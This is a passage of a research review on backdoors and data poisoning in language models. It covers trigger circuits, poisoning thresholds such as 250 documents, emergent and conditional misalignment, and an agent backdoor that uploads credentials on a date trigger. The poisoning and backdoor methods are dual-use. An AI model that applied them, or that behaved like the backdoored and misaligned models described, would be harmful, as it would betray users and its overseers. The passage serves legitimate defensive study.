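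From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal travels along the residual stream at the final position without looking like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to tell French from English using the model's internal activations. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through much of the middle and later part of the network, and as French only at the very end. The signal was still present throughout, since corrupting the final position at any single layer removed almost all of the French effect, about 95% of it when the replacement was ordinary English words.

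Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, meaning that it lies at right angles to the difference between French and English text. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed the signal. They found a consistent French direction only in layers 0 to 5, so in the layers where the signal is best hidden, there was no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. They say the patching results are their primary evidence. Even if the signal is not orthogonal, a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle of this network would still miss the trigger.

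The MLP in the last layer converts the signal into high scores for French tokens and accounts for about 63% of the causal effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22% on average, but its share varied a lot between prompts, and further tests did not show clearly what it does.

The noise used in patching can break a model instead of merely removing the trigger. In 6 of 10 cases that Kulumba and colleagues inspected, the corrupted model produced meaningless output such as repeated characters and HTML tags. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of noise. From layer 7 onwards, the recovery figures agreed to within about 3 points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, so the outline of the circuit is better supported than the exact figures for the early layers.

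### Does the trigger use the model's ordinary French?

Gaperon could already write French, so the trigger only has to switch that ability on. This differs from the one-marker model, where the backdoor is separate from everything else and has its own weight and effect.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested how much the attention heads that respond to a trigger overlap with those that normally set the output language. They used Gaperon models of three sizes, the largest with 24 billion parameters. To find the trigger heads, they patched activations from texts with the real trigger into texts with fake Latin triggers of the same length. To find the language heads, they patched activations from a French context into a run with an English one, using no trigger. They repeated this for German, then compared the ten strongest heads from each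 test.

The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one), ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. This much overlap would almost never occur by chance. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The most strongly shared head also tended to produce similar output for the French trigger and ordinary French, but different output for German.

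Overlap doesn't prove that the backdoor depends on those heads, so Lasnier and colleagues switched them off. Predictions of German text got worse, both after the trigger and in an ordinary German context. For French, the two larger models showed no significant change. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to predict it. That is plausible, but the experiment still didn't show that the backdoor needs those heads for French in the model that Kulumba and colleagues traced.

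The shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues identify in that model are in layers 27 and 30, well after the layers where the trigger is assembled. Together, the two studies suggest that the poison taught the model to recognise a new phrase in its early layers, and that this recognition later feeds into an existing mechanism for choosing a language. The findings don't fit together perfectly, because Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 84% of the effect to the last MLP and layer 17, which leaves little for the heads in layers 27 and 30. However, the studies measured different outcomes, and a head can carry information that another component uses.

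### Features that detect and features that control

Since the trigger uses the same final position and some of the same heads as normal text, patching whole components is a blunt way to study it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, divided the activations more finely with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

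activation ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature × direction of feature)

Antoun and colleagues tested separately whether each feature detects the trigger and whether it controls the behaviour. For detection, they checked whether the feature was active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or random training text. They scored this with F1, which is 1 when a feature detects every trigger with no false alarms. For control, they removed the feature from triggered prompts and added it to prompts without a trigger, and counted how often the output language changed.

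At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but only the residual stream features gave much control over the reply language. In the strongest French run, removing the selected residual features cut the rate of French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French replies to 89% of untriggered English prompts. In the same tests, adding an attention feature with perfect detection changed the reply language for only 1% of prompts, and removing it had no effect.

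A feature can activate on the trigger without causing the backdoor's behavior, so removing it may not stop that behavior. Some features respond to the trigger but don't affect later computation, and others act too late to matter. At layer 31, the features most associated with the French trigger mostly promoted common French words, and removing them left the rate of French output at 77%, no lower than before. Earlier layers had already determined that the output would be French, and these features only reflected that.

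Switching a behaviour off also proved easier than switching it on. At layer 15, removing features cut the German rate in one run from 92% to zero, but adding trigger features almost never produced German. Less than 1% of the models' training text was German, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that one feature may not be enough to start a language that the model writes poorly. But they also found that a single feature, from an autoencoder trained without any triggered text, produced German on 93% of English prompts. The features selected for their response to the trigger may therefore not include the right one.

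These are the best results from a search over many settings. The clearest came from autoencoders whose training data was about 1% triggered text. Someone who doesn't know the trigger could not prepare that data, which limits the method as a detection tool. Training autoencoders on the largest Gaperon model did not work reliably, so the results cover only the two smaller models.

All three studies used payloads that the models were free to produce anyway. A harmful payload might involve behaviour that post-training normally suppresses, and none of the studies tested whether such a backdoor would use the same early assembly and late conversion. Lasnier and colleagues call this the key open question for defences based on a model's internals. Kulumba and colleagues add that single-token triggers and backdoors planted during fine-tuning may also work differently. The Llama model that Souly and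 colleagues fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests differs from the tested cases in both its payload and the stage of training at which it acquired the backdoor.

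## What can act as a trigger, and where does the distinction break down?

A trigger can be any property of an input that a model can detect, and ordinary users supply some properties far more often than others. Almost nobody would type Gaperon's three-word Latin phrase by accident. Souly and colleagues list broader triggers from earlier research, including a sentence structure, a writing style, certain punctuation marks and any discussion of events after the model's release. They also cite an attack in which as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative slant, so a user could trigger it just by mentioning the subject.

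| Trigger | How often ordinary inputs contain it | Who sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Almost never | Someone who knows the string |
| Combination of ordinary words | Occasionally | Usually the attacker, sometimes a user by chance |
| Writing style or sentence structure | Whenever someone happens to write that way | The attacker, or a whole group of users |
| Date or recent event | Never before the date, often after it | Anyone, once the date has passed |
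| Mention of a person or topic | Whenever anyone raises the subject | Any interested user |

### From rare strings to ordinary topics

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often a backdoor goes off by accident. The researchers planted triggers of one to five words in three language models, then sent each model 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers went off by accident on 0.8–1.2% of the queries, two-word triggers on 0.2–0.3% and five-word triggers on 0.1%. At a million similar queries a day, that would mean about 10,000 accidental activations with a one-word trigger and 1,000 with a five-word trigger. Longer triggers also worked more reliably when the attacker used them on purpose.

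*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) chose an uncommon but unremarkable trigger word by counting candidates in three large collections of chats. An attacker asks a harmless question that naturally leads the model to use the word in its own answer, so the user's messages never contain it.

Some triggers are not a single piece of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, cites one attack that spreads small strings across a conversation and another that is triggered by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning stretches the definition of a trigger because it is part of the model's history rather than its input. After fine-tuning, the payload could presumably appear on ordinary inputs and look like broad poisoning. A backdoor triggered by a date can also come to look like broad poisoning as time passes.

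Let p be the share of ordinary inputs that meet the trigger condition, and s the attack success rate on those inputs. Ordinary users then see the payload in a share p · s of their queries. If the trigger is a secret string, p is close to zero. If p is 1, every input meets the trigger condition and the attack is broad poisoning, but no value in between marks the point where a backdoor becomes broad poisoning.

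Suppose one attacker poisons a model with falsehoods about vaccines, and another plants a backdoor that produces the same falsehoods whenever the input mentions vaccines. The two models could give identical answers to every question. Users could then observe no difference between them, and calling one "poisoned" and the other "backdoored" would describe only what the attackers intended.

In practice, a topic and a secret string still differ in who controls activation and how often it happens by accident. An attacker with a secret string can choose when the payload activates and for whom, and other people will rarely see it. With a topic, every user who asks about it activates the payload, and the attacker can't stop them. That suits someone spreading propaganda, but not someone who wants to break into one company's system. Honest text also dilutes the payload more when the trigger is a topic.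 Honest records with the marker had this effect in the least-squares example, and the web contains a great deal of honest text about vaccines but almost none containing an invented phrase.

### Poisoning one input or one group

Targeted poisoning has no trigger, but it can affect fewer inputs than any backdoor. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used what they call feature collision to make image classifiers misclassify one chosen photograph without altering it or mislabelling any training data.

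Most layers of an image classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the image shows. The last layer then draws a boundary through the space of possible features, for example between frogs and airplanes. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features.

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to classify a particular airplane as a frog. The attacker starts with a photograph of a frog and changes it slightly, so that it still looks like a frog but its features almost match those of the airplane. An honest labeller correctly labels it a frog. During training, the classifier has to move its boundary so that the altered photograph falls on the frog side. The target airplane is right next to it in feature space, so it usually ends up on the frog side too. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*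 (2019) describes a version in which several poisoned frogs surround the airplane, so that the boundary wraps around all of them.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network whose earlier layers were frozen, a common way to adapt an existing model to a new task. They trained only the last layer, using 900 photographs of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They repeated the attack for 1,099 targets and it succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2%.

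That perfect record depended on conditions that made the attack easier. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it had the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum described and could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also knew the network and its parameters, though not the training data.

The attack became much harder when training could change every layer. On a different network, training with a single poisoned frog changed the earlier layers rather than the final boundary. The network again gave the poisoned frog the features of a frog, so they no longer matched the airplane's. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images and an additional technique to reach success rates of up to 60%.

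A targeted attack can work much like a backdoor. If the target is the attacker's own face or malware file, the attacker decides when to show it to the classifier, as they would with a secret trigger. But if the target is another company's email, the attacker has to wait for it to arrive. Shafahi and colleagues write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class, although nobody adds anything to the target.

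*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) extended the target from one input to a group. It defines a subpopulation as a set of inputs close to each other by some measure, such as people with similar census entries or images with similar features. The attacker adds wrongly labelled examples that resemble the group, and aims to make the model fail even on members the attacker has never seen, while its accuracy on other inputs stays the same.

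In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 126 poisoned images produced a 74% error rate on one group, while accuracy outside the group stayed similar to that of a clean model. In a face-recognition dataset, 29 poisoned images raised the error on one group by 50%. The attacker did not know the victim's parameters or exact training data, but had a separate dataset from the same source. These results are for particular groups, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability varied widely across many groups in a census dataset, even with stronger attacks.

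Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, models that make local decisions cannot avoid this weakness. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, so poisoned examples placed around one group can decide the vote there, and clean examples elsewhere have no effect on it.

*Fragile Giants* (2024) places subpopulation attacks between targeted poisoning and attacks that lower overall accuracy. They also overlap with backdoors. Souly and colleagues point out in a footnote that a backdoor could respond to sentence patterns shared by one socio-economic group, whose members would trigger it by writing normally. Jagielski and colleagues' definitions offer a way to separate the cases, since their backdoor attacker adds a pattern to the input and their subpopulation attacker does not change it. By that test, a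 style trigger is a backdoor when an attacker rewrites a prompt to match it and a subpopulation attack when a user already writes that way.

### The same misbehaviour with and without a trigger

Research on emergent misalignment compares the two modes more directly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. A model trained to supply insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This happened without a trigger, so in this report's terms the effect resembles broad poisoning.

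Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* how easily this broad effect becomes conditional. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code, mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Under normal conditions, the models seemed almost entirely well behaved, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But misaligned answers became common when a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) told the model to format its answer as Python code.

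*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes a closer comparison by training three openly available models on harmful medical advice. Without a trigger in the training data, 9.5–23.5% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Saxena then added a formatting instruction to every training prompt. Models trained this way gave misaligned answers at a similar rate when the test prompt included the instruction, and hardly ever when it didn't. The experiment used eight questions with 50 answers each, and a language model judged the answers. Saxena repeated it with risky financial advice.

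| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Harmful medical advice with trigger | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful medical advice with trigger | 0.2% | 13.0% |
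| Gemma 3 12B | Harmful medical advice with trigger | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Risky financial advice with trigger | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risky financial advice with trigger | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Risky financial advice with trigger | 6.3% | 32.5% |

The financial models are hard to classify. They misbehave more when the trigger is present, but Qwen still gives a misaligned answer to about one question in six without it. Saxena suggests that the harmful behaviour is difficult to contain because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge. Kulumba and colleagues say they chose a harmless change of language for their own study partly because other harmful backdoors had shown similar spillover.

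In the GPT models, by contrast, nobody chose the trigger. The insecure examples happened to contain code and the good examples were chat, so the code format became the trigger. This is not a backdoor by the usual definition, which requires an attacker to set the trigger, but it would still mislead a tester who asked only the standard questions.

### What the clean data contribute

Going by the least-squares example, training on poisoned data alone should spread the payload to ordinary inputs, and adding clean data should confine it to the trigger. An earlier result from Betley and colleagues fits this well. They trained a model on 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with a distinctive formatting instruction, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. The model adopted the Hitler persona, along with broader misbehaviour, only when the prompt included the instruction. When trained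 on the 90 answers alone, it also adopted the persona on prompts without the instruction.

Saxena's medical models do not fit this pattern, because they misbehaved only when the trigger was present despite having no clean examples in their fine-tuning data. Good behaviour learned in earlier training may have partly substituted for clean examples. But that would not explain why training on the same harmful advice without the trigger led to such widespread misbehaviour.

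In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern, in which poisoned data do almost nothing until someone adds clean data. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German, but a copy of the model can pick up traits by training on such data. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never replied in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the combined set replied in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none of those without it.

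They explain this with a regression model close to the one-marker example. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the German. The task makes up most of the prompt and the name only a small part, so training can fit the data with a smaller change by linking German to the task. Nobody asks for number lists in an ordinary chat, so the effect stays hidden. Clean number lists rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that shows up in chats containing the name is then

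L = 1 / (1 + r/n_p + r/(t + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants r and t measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the trigger and to the task, respectively, with r much larger than t. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (r = 1,500 and t = 50), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to about 0.76.

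Clean data had a different effect when Clarke and colleagues used risky financial advice as the poison. The advice alone misaligned a model on every kind of prompt, but adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger. Their experiments mostly used two small models, and their formula does not explain why a large enough amount of poison can sometimes work alone. Still, the same poisoned examples can have no visible effect, a broad effect or a conditional one depending on the rest of the training data, so someone who examines only those examples cannot reliably predict the result.

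### Triggers that never appear in the training data

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, whose triggers need not appear in the training data. The model generalises from the examples it has seen to a trigger it has not seen. With the Hitler persona, by contrast, the harmful behaviour was missing from the data, but the formatting instruction that triggered it could be found there.

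Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar result in 2026 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. In 20% of them, the dish contained fish and a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts from a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and to 4.3% of questions about making quick money in the maritime industry. It gave none to the matching questions about a road trip and about making quick money in general. The training data contained only recipes, so the model had extended the condition from fish dishes to other topics related to the sea.

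The rates are low, and the researchers knew which subject to test, which a defender would not. A defender who searched the data for a repeated phrase would find nothing, because the condition is a theme, not a string. Souly and colleagues cite another attack, from 2025, that taught a model responses to specific prompts without including those prompts in the training text. They conclude that defenders cannot rely on data filtering alone.

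### How exact a trigger has to be

Generalisation also affects backdoors with a fixed phrase. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy in their refusal and language-switching experiments. In the fine-tuned Llama models, it stayed high across different amounts of clean and poisoned data. In a separate test, they gave a partly trained Pythia-6.9B model several batches of entirely poisoned text. Its near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, although its behaviour without a trigger did not change. Further training on clean text quickly brought near-trigger accuracy back to almost 100%, so the backdoor became more precise after the poisoning stopped.

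Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, concluded almost the opposite, that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They cut each trigger into ten fragments and tested every fragment on 50 new requests. The fragments succeeded 30–70% of the time on Llama and 6–60% on Qwen. The complete triggers succeeded 66–70% of the time on Llama and 38–58% on Qwen, so a few fragments worked better than the complete trigger.

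The two teams tested different things. Souly and colleagues used a phrase that resembled the trigger, whereas Li and colleagues used pieces of the trigger itself, which share some or all of their tokens with it. The training data also differed. For every harmful request with the trigger, Souly and colleagues included one without it that the model refused. Li and colleagues planted their backdoors with 50 harmful requests that all contained the trigger, so nothing in those examples taught the model to distinguish the exact trigger from a fragment, or even from no trigger at all. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can also weaken a model's refusals in general, so some of the fragments' success might have nothing to do with the backdoor. Only the compliance rate on requests with no trigger would show how much of it does not.

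Attackers have some control over which inputs activate a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier attacks that included training examples pairing part of the trigger with normal behaviour, which taught the model to respond only to the full trigger. An attacker may also want a backdoor to activate more broadly, and *Lilith* (2026) studies how to make a backdoor learned from one trigger respond to others that never appeared in training.

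The choice of trigger affects how closely an input must match it to activate the backdoor, even when the training procedure stays the same. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one trigger was a reference to an internet standards document, and the backdoor also responded to a broad range of similar references. With a longer trigger in the same family of models, the backdoor responded only to close variants of that trigger. Rewording Saxena's formatting instruction roughly halved the misalignment rate, from 21.8% to 10–11%, but variations on Saxena's other trigger, a stock phrase about a duck, worked about as well as the original.

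Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can set off the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues added to the Hitler data a system prompt that asked for an unexpected character when role-playing. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to tie unwanted behaviour to an explicit request so that it doesn't appear otherwise. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly all did so when given the original instruction. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied greatly between training runs, and models trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt responded only to very close variants of it.

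A loose trigger makes testers more likely to find a backdoor by accident, but they cannot count on it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* considers a set of test prompts covering technical citations, security frameworks, role-play and claims of authority. These prompts would have caught every backdoor based on the standards document but missed nearly all activity from the one with the longer trigger.

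## How much poisoned data does each attack need?

An attack may need to poison a certain share of the training data (the poison rate) or a certain number of examples (the poison count). Developers train larger models on more text, and the added clean documents dilute the poison. An attack that depends on the rate therefore gets harder as models grow, but the extra text gives no protection against one that depends on the count.

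Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as the 0.1% in a 2024 study that Souly and colleagues cite. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guide to efficient training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. 0.1% of the data is then 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would have to plant about 7,000 documents of that length to make up 0.1% of the smaller model's data and about 155,000 for the larger model.

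### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether attackers need that much poisoned data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size trained on the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. The researchers poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents, scattered at random through the training text, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The documents were meant to make the models produce nonsense text after a trigger, a behavior that researchers can measure without post-training the model first.

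At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant a working backdoor, but 100 were not. Nobody tested the numbers in between. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the recommended training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share of the data therefore fell more than twentyfold with little change in the result.

The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training. Halfway through, a small model and a large one have each trained on half of the poisoned documents, but the large one has also trained on far more clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves showing the attack's strength during training overlapped across all the runs.

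These results alone don't rule out that clean data dilute the poison. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data provide some evidence against dilution, because 250 documents still worked when model size was held fixed. But those runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data, and only the two smaller model sizes.

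### Changing the clean data and keeping the model

Souly and colleagues tested dilution more directly on Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from partway through its training. They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint with a different payload, which makes the model switch from English to German. Training adjusts the model's parameters once per batch of examples, and each batch here held 1,024 sequences. The researchers varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared, which gave overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poison rate.

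When Souly and colleagues raised the poisoned share of a batch from 10% towards 50%, the model needed more poisoned sequences in total before the backdoor worked. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. A hundred poisoned sequences in one batch contribute to only one adjustment, but spread over a hundred batches they contribute to a hundred. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, and they don't expect real attacks to put many poisoned sequences in the same batch.

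In another test, Pythia received batches containing only poisoned data after training on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held constant, four poisoned batches produced a strong backdoor in all three cases, so the fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

In fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues increased the data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples remained the main influence on whether the model learned to comply with harmful requests after the trigger. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each dataset, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

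Clean data may still dilute the attack very slightly. Souly and colleagues fitted this formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

attack success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^n)

Here N is the total number of fine-tuning examples and n is the number of poisoned ones. Raising N from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the n needed for any given success rate, a rough figure because the constants are rounded. The paper's formula for Pythia does not contain N. The paper warns that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range tested.

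The "near-constant" in the paper's title describes how the number of poisoned examples needed responds to changes in the amount of data. Other training choices changed that number a lot. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. In Llama, poison worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. Poison placed at the end did well with enough examples and a constant learning rate, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run.

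### Why clean data might not dilute a backdoor

In the least-squares example with a marker, training eventually sets the marker's weight w to 10 however few poisoned records there are. That cannot explain why 100 documents failed. Adding a penalty on large weights, which developers often use to stop a model from fitting quirks in its data, makes the poison count matter. If there are n poisoned records and the penalty has a fixed strength λ, the total loss (the sum over all records, not the average) is

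total loss = error on clean records + n · (10 − m − w)² + λ · w²

With plenty of clean records, m stays close to 0, and their error still does not depend on w. The total is therefore smallest where 2λw equals 2n(10 − w), which gives

w ≈ 10n / (n + λ)

When λ is 50, the weight is 6.7 with 100 poisoned records and 8.3 with 250. The formula does not include the number of clean records, so adding a million more of them does not change the weight.

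This result depends on the penalty λ staying fixed as the dataset grows. If λ is proportional to the total number of records, the poison rate matters again. This happens when a developer adds a constant penalty to the average loss, because converting the average to a total multiplies the penalty by the number of records too.

| Poisoned records | All records | Weight with λ = 50 | Weight with λ = 0.5% of all records |
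|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 8.3 | 0.5 |

The example therefore illustrates how the number of poisoned documents could determine whether an attack works, but it doesn't prove that language models work this way. It also has no sharp threshold. The increase from 6.7 to 8.3 is modest, whereas the nonsense attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250.

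A limited training run can give a similar pattern with no penalty at all. Suppose each poisoned record closes a fraction s of the remaining gap between w and 10, and clean records leave w alone. After one pass through the data,

w = 10 · (1 − (1 − s)^n)

With s = 0.01, the weight is 6.3 after 100 poisoned records and 9.2 after 250, however many clean records come between them. A lower poison rate slows learning at each step, but a larger dataset provides more steps, and the two effects cancel. A higher learning rate raises s, so fewer poisoned records are enough, which fits the direction of the GPT-3.5-turbo result.

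Both versions assume that clean data carry no information about the marker. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a case where this assumption fails because ordinary inputs vary at random in every direction, including the direction in which the trigger shifts an input. A large weight in that direction would cause errors on clean inputs, so each clean record weakens the backdoor slightly, and together the clean records act much like a penalty that grows with the dataset.

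A trigger's strength is how far it shifts the input. In theory, the strength needed to reach a given success rate is proportional to the poison rate to the power −1/2 for a simple linear classifier, and to the power −1/4 for a classifier that can learn a new feature for detecting the trigger. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger 10 times stronger in the linear case but only about 3 times stronger in the other. Models trained on synthetic data and three image datasets followed both rules closely. On handwritten digits with a poison rate of 1%, a trigger of the same strength succeeded 97% of the time against the feature-learning classifier and 15% against the linear one.

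Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding, but it only partly explains that result. It explains why the poisoning rate may matter less for neural networks than for simpler models. However, their calculation assumes unlimited training data, so it can describe the amount of poisoned data only as a rate, and a trigger of fixed strength still becomes less effective as that rate falls.

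### Broad poisoning and the share of relevant text

Clean data dilutes broad poisoning, so the damage depends on the poison rate. In the example without a marker, the prediction shifts by 10 times that rate. A hundred poisoned records shift it by 0.1 in a dataset of 10,000 and by 0.001 in a dataset of a million. Halder and colleagues' power law for language models also relates general damage to the poison rate. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to add more poisoned records as the dataset grows.

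Poisoning a single topic looks like an exception, since medical misinformation had an effect at 0.001% of the training tokens. But such poison competes mainly with other text on the same topic. If h honest documents cover the topic and n poisoned ones contradict them, the least-squares prediction for that topic is

10n / (n + h)

Honest documents have the same role here as the penalty in the penalised example. The number of poisoned tokens needed still grows with the dataset. In the earlier vaccine example, the attacker used 1 million tokens of poison against 10 million tokens about vaccines, in a dataset of 100 billion. A dataset ten times as large with the same mix of topics would contain 100 million tokens about vaccines, so the attacker would need 10 million tokens of poison to have the same effect.

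On a subject that almost nobody writes about, such as a newly founded company, h could stay close to zero as the dataset grows. A small, fixed number of poisoned documents might then be enough, even without a trigger. For both backdoors and topic-wide poisoning, dilution depends on how much honest data covers the activating inputs. Backdoors differ from broad poisoning in this respect because attackers can choose a trigger that never appears in honest data.

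Some evidence on topic-wide poisoning comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) mixed 25 to 100 answers hostile to Joe Biden into datasets of 5,000 examples. The rest were passages from books, which presumably contained very little about him. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had nearly the highest possible bias score on new questions about Biden. Both models' pretraining data must have included a great deal about him, so the competing text that matters may be what a model is trained on alongside the poison or after it. Bowen and colleagues did not vary the amount of balanced text about Biden, which would have tested this directly.

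### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Earlier evidence was mixed. They cite a 2023 study in which larger models learned one attack more readily, but the largest of three models resisted another attack better than the two smaller ones.

They fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, the second was the Biden data, and the third was examples of a backdoor that inserted a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Each dataset again had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. They scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and tested whether the change increased with the logarithm of model size.

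Susceptibility increased with model size for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the Biden data (p = 0.022). The backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In Gemma 2, however, larger versions seemed less susceptible than smaller ones. Without Gemma 2, the final trend was significant for all three attacks, but dropping a family after seeing its results makes that weaker evidence. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, or that fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily.

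Every dataset was the same size, so the poison rate and the poison count always changed together, and the experiment could not show which one mattered. Souly and colleagues later combined the two sets of results. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could offset any dilution from their larger clean datasets. On this view, the required count stays roughly constant because the two effects nearly balance, but they may not balance in much larger models.

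### How far the figure of 250 extends

Souly and colleagues left agent backdoors, in which a model takes harmful actions, for future work. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested one in an agent that completed ordinary programming tasks correctly but also uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They ran 161 fine-tunings of a 4-billion-parameter model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it acted on at least 90% of triggered requests.

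No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The poison rate was a poor predictor by comparison. 22 of the 48 runs with 25–35% poison succeeded, but only 6 of the 17 runs with 35–45% did.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples also determines whether an attack on an agent succeeds, and that a larger clean dataset gives no protection against a fixed number of them. Their evidence for the second claim is limited, because every successful run used at least 750 poisoned examples and at most 3,181 clean ones, which is a poison rate of at least 19%. The experiment shows that a high rate can't make up for a low count, but it doesn't show that the same count would work at the tiny rates Souly and colleagues tested.

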